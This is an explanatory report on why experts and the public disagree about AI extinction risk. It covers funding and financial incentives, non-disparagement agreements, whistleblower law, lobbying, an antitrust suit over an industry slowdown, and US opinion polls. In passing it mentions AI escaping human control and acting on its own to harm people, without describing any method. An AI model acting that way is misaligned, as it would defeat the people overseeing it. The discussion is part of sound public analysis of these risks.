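None of the individual guesses is outlandish, but the answers differ by a factor of more than 70. Each calculation covers only one path, the sceptic's to disaster and the worried person's to safety. People also tend to forget that each step's probability should be estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened. An AI that had already escaped human control would find the later steps towards disaster much easier, and a society that had already solved alignment would find the later steps towards safety easier too. Arithmetic can't settle which default is right, but writing out both calculations would at least force each side to look for the paths it had ignored.

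The groups also differed in what they counted as evidence. The sceptics wanted demonstrations and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, because they thought the world was complicated and, as Blake put it, "reality usually overwhelms theory". The worried group replied that past experience is a poor guide to something with no precedent, and that a demonstration might come too late. Both views have some support from history, since many elegant predictions about technology have failed, as have many assurances that little would change.

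Rosenberg and colleagues inferred this difference in outlook from what participants wrote and said. They did not measure it separately, and they mention personality, professional training and social incentives as other possible influences. So it would be wrong to attribute 5% of the split to observable facts and the other 95% to outlook. For people who already know the arguments, events before 2030 probably account for a small part of the disagreement, while slower-moving facts about AI's goals and society's response account for a larger part that nobody can yet measure. Until those facts are known, people rely on their outlook, which also affects how they interpret new facts.

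Rosenberg and colleagues, for example, asked the participants to imagine that the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, several times faster than normal. Ten of the 22 said this would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would mean dangerous AI was close, while others thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI.

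## What incentives lead researchers to play down capabilities or dangers?

Money and reputation may also help explain why people who know the same arguments reach different conclusions. A professor may depend on a technology company's grants, and an engineer may own shares that would lose value if governments slowed AI down. Some of these interests reward people for playing down AI's capabilities or dangers, while others reward exaggeration.

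An AI company may gain from both exaggerating AI's capability and playing down its danger. When it is raising money, it wants investors to believe that its next model will do the work of thousands of people, and it wants customers and legislators to believe that the model is safe. An academic who has spent 20 years on methods that language models are displacing has more to gain from doubting the models' capability.

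| Who | Helpful belief about capability | Helpful belief about danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI company seeking investors and customers | AI will soon be very powerful | The danger is manageable |
| AI company that wants rules to hold back its rivals | AI will soon be very powerful | The danger is great, and few companies can handle it |
| Academic whose methods language models are displacing | Current AI is limited | It is too limited to be catastrophic |
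| AI safety organisation seeking donations | AI will soon be very powerful | The danger is great and neglected |

A claim may be true even if a motive explains why someone makes it. Vaccine makers profit from saying that their vaccines work, and the vaccines often do work. People may also have held a belief before they had a motive to promote it. Yann LeCun now has a commercial stake in doubts about language models, but he was already predicting that they would be short-lived when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was investing heavily in them.

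### Who pays for academic research?

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) checked whether 267 tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had. The share rose to 84% when they also counted past jobs, internships and support during graduate study. Among those who had published on the ethics or fairness of AI, the shares were 58% and 97%.

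These percentages exclude everyone whose funding was unknown, including 118 people in the first count. If none of those 118 had taken company money, the 52% would fall to 29%, and if all had, it would rise to 73%.

Abdalla and Abdalla's tables give the same figure, 58%, for people who work on ethics and for everyone who works on AI, so the companies may have been paying for AI research in general rather than trying to win over their critics.

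Money can influence research without anyone lying. Companies choose which projects to support, applicants learn what companies like, and some questions go unstudied because nobody will fund the work. Tobacco companies used this influence deliberately. From the 1950s, they gave independent scientists hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly for research that had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. They also looked for studies that would link lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds. Outsiders learned the motive only when lawsuits exposed internal documents in the 1990s.

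Abdalla and Abdalla accept that they can't prove technology companies have any such intention. They also didn't measure whether academics who took company money held different opinions from those who didn't. The study shows that companies have plenty of opportunity to influence academics, but not that they have changed anyone's view of AI risk. It covers only four elite departments, and the wider count gives an old internship the same weight as a decade of grants.

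Company funding looks much less dominant in a count of papers. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of papers acknowledged funding from industry, while 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding. The first study treats a professor who won one Google award in 2012 as company-funded for life, whereas Gnewuch and Ruas count only papers that acknowledge company funding. The 10% figure is probably too low, because researchers don't always report the funding they receive. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), scientists differ in whether they declare past funding, special access to data or collaboration with a company as a competing interest.

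Papers with industry funding were also three times as likely to be highly cited as those with other funding (12% against 4%). That could mean companies steer the field, or that they pick good researchers and give them more computing power.

Company money could push opinion on extinction in either direction. A company might want academics to say that its products will never escape control. But it might also prefer that they study a hypothetical takeover in 2050 instead of discrimination by a product it sells today. Critics of extinction talk suspect roughly this second motive.

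### Salaries, shares and silence

People who work for AI companies have much more money at stake than most professors. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

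The sums have grown since then. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that in September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion. An employee who owned 0.001% of a trillion-dollar company would have shares worth $10 million, and would lose $2 million if a slowdown cut the share price by a fifth.

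Pay is one of several things that keep worried researchers at work. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal on an online forum, suggests that researchers pledge to stop work for some months if enough of their peers do the same. Its author expects many to refuse for fear of losing their income, career or reputation. Foreign researchers in America might have only 60 days to find a new employer to sponsor their visas. The author also warns that the public may take the researchers' continued work as a sign that they think it is safe. But many may feel powerless to change anything by leaving.

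OpenAI's exit agreement gave even former employees a financial reason to stay quiet. Vox reported in May 2024 that the agreement barred them from ever criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces part of that report and Sam Altman's reply, in which he said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he was "genuinely embarrassed" by the provision allowing it, and that he hadn't known about it. But according to Gizmodo, documents that Vox later obtained had his signature on them, and some employees had only a week to choose between signing and losing their shares.

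OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their shares or enforce the non-disparagement terms. The company said it was "incredibly sorry" that it had not changed the language sooner, according to NBC Los Angeles. Kokotajlo kept his shares.

Such agreements distort what outsiders learn from insiders. If only satisfied former employees can talk freely, the company will look safer than its own staff believe it is. But the terms covered all criticism, so they would also have silenced anyone who thought OpenAI's models were overrated.

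In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and held information about risks that they had little duty to share. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked companies for four things:

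- no agreements that prohibit criticism about risk, and no financial retaliation for it;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body;
- a culture that lets staff voice concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

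California has since passed SB 53, a frontier AI law that protects some of these people. It bans contracts that stop "covered employees" from reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities. The legal definition of such a risk, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, requires a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can safely report a breach of the law. But only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule, so an engineer who discovers one while training a model may not qualify.

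A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to go further. They say it is unclear whether any existing law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and told a government agency.

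Companies can also restrict what their scientists publish. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its researchers to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams before publishing on certain subjects. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google after managers told her to withdraw the "stochastic parrots" paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. Google's managers said the paper ignored relevant research, but a company that sells language models also has reason to dislike a paper that questions whether they understand language and criticises the harm they do.

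### The fear of looking foolish

Researchers also care what their colleagues think of them. Some of the best evidence comes from Severin Field's 25 interviews about recursive self-improvement. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes a split between universities and the leading companies.

All the interviewees at the companies said their colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself, and several said their bosses encouraged it. In universities, one interviewee said, people feel they can't talk about it or "we'll, lose funding or something". Another said anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said academics treat scepticism as a mark of competence, so someone who doesn't criticise an idea seems to know too little. The broken promises that led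 to the AI winters had strengthened this habit.

An academic who privately gives a 5% chance of extinction might therefore keep quiet, and colleagues with the same estimate might each think they were alone. The word "doomer" makes this more likely. People use it both for those who are nearly certain that AI will kill everyone and for those who only think the risk deserves attention, so a researcher who admits to the second view can sound as if they hold the first.

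Company researchers have reputations to protect too. Someone who thinks recursive self-improvement is a fantasy may not want to say so in an office where the leadership takes it seriously. Field and colleagues' interviewees mostly said that their colleagues agreed with them, which could be because people conform or because like-minded people choose the same employers. One interviewee instead attributed the split to experience, saying that people at the companies had watched several years of rapid progress from up close and had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong.

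Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited ten of their 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The quotations show that some academics feel this pressure, but they don't show how many would change their stated views without it.

### Doubt as a political tool

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued that companies might one day use scepticism about superintelligence the way tobacco and oil companies had used doubt about cancer and climate change. Tobacco companies could make regulation seem premature by persuading politicians and the public that the science was unsettled, without having to convince scientists that smoking was safe.

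Baum saw several reasons why this might happen again. Large, profitable companies were developing AI and would want to avoid restrictions. There were already honest sceptics whom a company could fund and promote. And since nobody has built a superintelligence, doubt about it could last longer than doubt about cigarettes, which researchers could settle by counting deaths. He also described a milder version, in which academics play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding.

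He distinguished intellectual scepticism from politicised scepticism, which serves some purpose other than understanding the subject, and thought that most of the scepticism he found in 2018 was honest. The sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and only two of the 45 AGI projects in a survey he cited dismissed concerns about AGI's risks. He warned that the survey result was little reassurance, because ExxonMobil's own scientists had accepted climate change while the company's publicity questioned it.

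The campaign money that Baum worried about has since arrived. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political action committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill.

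But the message has differed from the one Baum expected. Tobacco executives denied that their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Opponents of regulation have talked more about losing to China, burdening start-ups and having fifty different sets of state rules. Those arguments can persuade even people who think AI is dangerous, so the industry has had less need to manufacture doubt.

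The industry has been divided over regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. It had also supported California's SB 53, which a Silicon Valley group opposed. A California State Assembly analysis lists how legislators weakened that bill. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and withheld from the public companies' risk assessments of the models they use internally, which are often the most capable. The list doesn't show who persuaded the legislators, or whether they responded to better arguments or political pressure.

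Politicians can also dismiss warnings for their own reasons. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that President Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" in September, before signing a voluntary safety accord with the leading companies. Republican senators meanwhile blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Trump also called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy". That claim is about the motives of the people issuing the warnings, and even if true, it would not make AI systems easier to control.

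### What can people gain from alarm?

The oldest complaint about AI companies' warnings is that they are advertisements, and many researchers suspected this of the warnings about GPT-2. Field and colleagues' more sceptical interviewees argued that companies have reason to overstate what their systems can do because they answer to investors, not academic reviewers.

The advertising explanation is most plausible for warnings about capability that come with a reassurance. "Our model is so good at hacking that only trusted customers may have it" could work as a sales pitch. "We don't know how to control what we are building" is a much worse one, because customers don't want a product that might disobey them and legislators may act on the admission. Lau and colleagues report that by September 2026 Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.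 People who resign in order to warn, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic that month, have even less of a commercial motive, though they may gain attention and a new career.

Warnings can also draw attention away from more ordinary misconduct. When company leaders signed the extinction statement in 2023, the linguist Emily Bender replied that people should worry about "the real harms that corps" were doing, "not abt Skynet" (Fortune, 2023). A chief executive might well prefer a discussion of hypothetical machines to one about copyright or biased hiring software. But even if Altman had that motive, his warning could still have been correct.

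People who work on AI safety have the opposite incentive, to play up the dangers. Donors who believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic fund many of their salaries. A researcher at an organisation funded this way who decided that the risk was negligible would in effect be arguing for it to close. Few people would find that easy, and those who do reach that conclusion presumably leave, so the remaining staff still appear to agree.

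Open Philanthropy, the best-known donor, has also funded work that questions its beliefs. It gave a prize to Quintin Pope's essay against the "sharp left turn" and paid for the eight-week study that left its sceptical participants as sceptical as before. These examples don't show how a foundation worried about AI chooses among the many ordinary applications it gets.

Finally, a company may want rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. A large company can afford lawyers and safety teams that a small one can't, and rules against publishing powerful models would help companies that keep theirs secret. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

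The details of a proposed rule are a better test of whether a company is trying to crush smaller rivals than the tone of the person proposing it. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties apply to Anthropic but not to most start-ups, so Anthropic's support for the law is poor evidence of such an attempt. Supporting a licensing system that required every developer to pass the same expensive tests would be much more suspicious.

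### Is a slowdown a cartel?

Suspicion of AI companies' motives became a legal claim on 18 September 2026, when four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind those products on behalf of all such subscribers. They argue that the rivals illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, so subscribers get less for their money. Six days before the lawsuit, Dario Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed the same day.

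An AI company might want a joint slowdown even if it thought the danger was imaginary. AI companies spend billions of dollars on new models largely because their competitors do. If all of them slowed down together, each could save money without losing customers to the others.

Martin notes that AI shares fell that week, so investors did not seem to expect a profitable cartel. But the fall is weak evidence of what the AI companies themselves stood to gain, because OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet on the stock market, and a chipmaker's shares could fall because its customers were about to save money. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares. That looks like a real sacrifice, though outsiders can't tell when the sale would otherwise have happened.

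The plaintiffs do not deny that AI is dangerous. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes their lead lawyer as saying that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies govern its safety. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to collective restraint, which the complaint calls a "shortcut".

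Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei, who had foreseen the antitrust problem, asked the government in his essay for a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin the work. The plaintiffs will have to show that these public statements amounted to an agreement, but executives can support the same idea without agreeing to do anything.

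Whatever the court decides, the lawsuit gives company leaders a new reason to keep quiet. A lawyer may now tell an executive who privately agrees with a rival's warning that it is safer not to say so.

### Are company researchers less worried?

If pay determined what people believe, researchers at AI companies should be less worried than academics. The available evidence doesn't show this.

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that authors in industry and those in academia gave the same median probability, 5%, to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The two groups also gave identical medians for bad long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, but the industry group was slightly more hopeful about good ones. Its median was 12.75% for "extremely good" effects, compared with 10% among academics, and 30% for effects that were good on balance, compared with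 25%.

Field and colleagues' interviews are evidence against the hypothesis. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, and most of the interviewees who were relatively unconcerned about its dangers were academics. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies also signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. The petition is hard to reconcile with the idea that owning shares makes employees complacent, but the signatories were not simply defying their employers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording. A slowdown that bound every company would also hurt each one less than slowing down alone.

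Company researchers were therefore no less worried about the worst outcomes in either the survey or the interviews, but the two sources differ on whether they were more worried. The difference may partly reflect who counts as "industry". The survey category includes people at any kind of company, most of whom don't own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, while the interviews concentrated on frontier companies. Familiarity with the arguments may matter too, since company staff hear them at work and Field found in his survey that the people who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned.

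This doesn't rule out an effect of money, because people are not assigned to employers at random. Field and colleagues' interviewees said that "deep believers" in powerful AI tend to leave universities for the leading companies. Suppose these people would have put the risk at 15% had they stayed in academia, but a large shareholding lowers their estimate to 5%. If academics also put the risk at 5%, a survey would find no difference between the two groups, even though money had changed the estimates of those who left.

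Incentives may also change what people say more than what they think. Grace and colleagues' respondents answered in confidence, and the two groups gave the same median. The current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter were worried enough to sign, but all did so anonymously. If that pattern is common, company staff will understate their worries about danger in public, and academics may do the same for a different reason.

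A better test would be to ask the same researchers, in confidence, for separate estimates of AI's capability and danger before they join a company, after they receive shares and after they leave. If money has the effects suggested in the table at the start, new employees should come to expect powerful AI sooner while becoming less afraid of it.

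## How does the public see AI risk, and what moves its view?

Few members of the public own AI shares or depend on AI grants, and few have studied the arguments. But most Americans are uneasy about AI, mainly because of jobs, hacking and the loss of human skills. People can have all of these worries without ever thinking about machines escaping human control, so polls about "concern", catastrophe and priorities produce very different results, even among the same people.

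### One jump, then a plateau

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, has asked six times since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the results, including the latest survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026.

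| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all of the rise came between Pew's surveys in December 2022 and the summer of 2023. ChatGPT had come out two weeks before the first survey. Before the second, OpenAI released GPT-4, hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction, and AI became daily news. Pew's question can't show which of these mattered. Over the next three years, models became much stronger and warnings grew louder, but the national figure stayed where it was.

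Although overall concern has plateaued, the share who are mainly concerned has risen by 13 points since 2023 among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Each age group is only part of the sample, so changes of a few points could be chance, but changes this large probably aren't. Expectations about jobs may explain some of the rise among adults under 30. The share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

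Even among people who use AI every day, 48% are worried about it, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

### Polls that don't add up to a trend

In the autumn of 2026 several pollsters asked more pointed questions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran on 24–28 September. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right. In October, 57% of the 2,545 adults in a poll for ABC News and the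 *Washington Post* said AI was bad for society, according to KTRH's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026).

Comparing such figures with earlier ones can be misleading. In February, Pew found that 63% of respondents said AI was moving "too quickly". YouGov found 71% in early May, and the Associated Press poll found 64% in September. Read as a single trend, these results would suggest that alarm rose sharply in the spring and then subsided.

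But the polls asked different questions of different samples. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) shows that 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure". In the Associated Press poll, the three definite answers account for 99% of respondents. Among Pew's respondents who gave a definite answer, the share saying "too quickly" was

*63 / (63 + 19 + 2) = 75%*

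The same two polls therefore show either no change since February or a fall of about ten points, depending on how one counts the people who weren't sure. The 71% in May is no more certain, because when YouGov (2026) asked a similar question three weeks later, only Democrats reached 71%, with Republicans at 66% and independents at 59%.

Repeated surveys can show different trends. Pew's measure hardly moved between 2023 and 2026, whereas Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026. Gallup asks about AI's overall impact, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs, and people can become less worried about these while feeling no better about AI in their daily lives. The safest comparisons are between answers to the same question from the same pollster.

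### How many people expect a catastrophe?

People rarely mention extinction first when they describe their fears about AI. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* reports that their most common answer was that AI would erode human skills and connections. In the October 2026 poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would lead to hacking into secure systems, and 65% feared major job losses.

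Far fewer people expect AI to end humanity. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research group that works on social problems, surveyed 2,444 American adults about AI risk. It estimated that 9% of the population thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war, and AI ranked below every other specific threat on the list.

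Other polls that year seem to show a much more frightened public. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's news item, reported a YouGov poll of registered voters in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In a July poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 70% of voters agreed with the experts' statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

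| What Americans were asked in 2023 | Share who said yes |
|---|---|
| Could AI someday threaten the existence of the human race? | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | 70% |
| Is extinction caused by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years? | 22% |
| Is it at least moderately likely within 10 years? | 9% |
| Is AI the most likely cause of human extinction? | 4% |

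One person could consistently say yes to the first two questions and no to the other three. "Could someday" sets no date and no minimum probability, so somebody who puts the risk at 1% by 2500 can truthfully agree. Respondents can also call something a global priority without saying what should get less attention in return. Even so, when a student association put the same statement to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, only about 40% agreed, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

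The extinction figures are more than three years old. The majority CBS found in 2026 suggests that fear of AI acting by itself is now common, but "harm people" covers much more than extinction, including a self-driving car running someone over.

Priorities are harder still to measure. In an Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). This is strong evidence that the public doesn't share Washington's preoccupation with winning an AI race. It is weaker evidence that people fear a takeover, since keeping AI "under human control" could also mean having a person check a benefits decision. Respondents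 also didn't have to choose between AI and the cost of living or health care, as voters and governments must.

Polls by campaigners need particular care. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on developing superintelligence for now, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The sample was reasonable, but few people would say that a dangerous-sounding product should go ahead before anyone has shown it to be safe. Respondents might have been more evenly divided if the question had mentioned the possible downsides of delay.

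### More worried than the experts, and than most other countries

Experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public. In April 2025, Pew published a comparison of the views of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based experts, whom it found among authors and presenters at AI conferences. It ran both surveys between August and October 2024.

| | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
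| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |

One explanation is that experts know the technology better and see more of what it can do. Another is that they have chosen to make a career of it, are well paid, and are less likely than a truck driver or an illustrator to lose their jobs to it. Both are probably true, but Pew's figures don't show how much each contributes.

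None of the three questions behind these figures mentions catastrophe, so the gap also doesn't show that the two groups disagree about it. An AI researcher can be more excited than concerned while giving a 5% chance of human extinction, as many in the AI Impacts surveys presumably would. A member of the public can be very worried about deepfakes but think extinction is far-fetched.

American opinion is also unusual. When Pew asked its question in 25 countries in the spring of 2025, half of Americans and half of Italians were mainly concerned, compared with a median of 34% across the countries and only 16% in South Korea. People in these countries have access to much the same chatbots, so the differences must come largely from factors other than AI's abilities, such as trust in government, the job market or national press coverage of technology. Conclusions about the public based on American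 polls may therefore not hold in other countries.

### Far away, familiar and often repeated

Rethink Priorities estimated that 67% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, a premise that capability sceptics reject. Yet 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives.

Part of the explanation is that people who think the danger is decades away, if it exists at all, have more pressing things to worry about. The danger has come to seem somewhat nearer. In March 2026, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

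Feeling helpless can also make people calm about AI risk. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job. He said of the larger danger, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Pollsters who ask only about worry won't distinguish people who set a risk aside for this reason from people who think it is small.

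Theusch also brought up *The Terminator*, in which, he said, "the robots came back and killed everybody". Fiction helps people picture the danger, but it usually shows a machine becoming conscious. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a series of American surveys that found more concern about sentient AI than about AI in general. People who expect the danger to come from a conscious machine can dismiss it once they are told that chatbots aren't conscious.

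Some experts blame storytelling for the opposite mistake, taking the risk too seriously. In the interviews behind *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, participants complained that public ideas of AI come from science fiction instead of the state of the technology. One thought that AGI is easy to talk about because writers such as Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark tell such good stories, and that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. That is right, but good stories about a risk aren't evidence that it is small either.

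Newspapers have given readers a more respectable reason to dismiss AI risk. Price quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* article that called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and cited critics who found it closer to religion than research. The risk is hypothetical, but so is a full-scale nuclear war, and few people take that as a reason to stop worrying about one.

Repeated alarms may also wear people out. In a 2009 study of American tornado warnings, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a history of more false alarms. People there had apparently learned to ignore the warnings. AI has also had supposed false alarms, such as the one over GPT-2, and someone who has heard since 2023 that AI may soon end humanity could reasonably start to discount such warnings.

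The comparison with tornado warnings is imperfect, because people know within an hour whether a tornado has come, while a warning that AI might escape control "within decades" can't yet have proved false. The polls also show little sign of fatigue. Pew's measure of concern stayed level through three years of warnings, but it should have fallen if the public had stopped listening. The fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64 might be an exception, but 59% of those over 65, who have heard the same warnings, are still mainly concerned.

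### The room that filled with smoke

People also look to one another to decide whether something is an emergency. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked male students to fill in questionnaires, then pumped smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% left to report it within six minutes. Others sat with two strangers whom the experimenters had told to notice the smoke, shrug and carry on writing. Only 10% of these students reported it. The rest coughed, rubbed their eyes and kept writing, and afterwards said the smoke was something harmless, such as steam or air-conditioning vapour.

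Latané and Darley also put three ordinary students in the room together. If each had been as likely to act as a student alone, the chance that at least one would report the smoke would have been

*1 − 0.25³ = about 98%*

Somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. Each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, saw calm faces, and concluded that nothing was wrong.

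Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this to AI in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He argued that smoke already tells people about a fire, but an alarm also lets everyone know that everyone else knows, so they can leave without looking foolish. He thought no event would do this for AGI. He expected experts to keep saying it was decades away until shortly before it arrived, and people who waited for an agreed signal to start preparing too late.

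Severin Field's academic interviewees resemble the students in the smoke, as the essay anticipated. They feared that colleagues would call them crackpots if they talked about recursive self-improvement. The analogy also explains why the 2023 statement on extinction was one sentence long and had so many famous signatories. The statement made it easier for others to voice a worry without embarrassment.

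But the experiment is weak evidence for a claim about a whole society. Only ten students sat with the passive strangers, so the 10% is one person, and the true rate could be as high as about 45%, still well below 75%. Later research on real emergencies is more encouraging. Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander stepped in about nine times in ten, and that help was more likely when more people were present. However, AI risk is surely more like the wisp of smoke, which is harder to recognise than a fight.

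A larger problem with the analogy is that it assumes there is a fire. Latané and Darley had put the smoke there themselves, and the students could see it. With AI, people disagree about whether there are any signs of danger, and many of those who do nothing have thought about the question and have reasons. The well-read sceptics who spent 80 hours on the subject were not copying other people's reactions. Other people's calm is weak evidence of safety, but that doesn't make it evidence of danger.

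The public of 2026 doesn't fit the analogy very well. In the experiment everyone looked unconcerned, whereas a majority of Americans now tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. If people are holding back, it is probably because they don't know what to do, and an alarm wouldn't solve that.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics think warnings about extreme AI scenarios distract people from present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, described in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran the first in the United States in February 2024, the second in the United States and Britain that May, and the third in the United States in June.

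Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, all on one of three topics: existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter if they happened.

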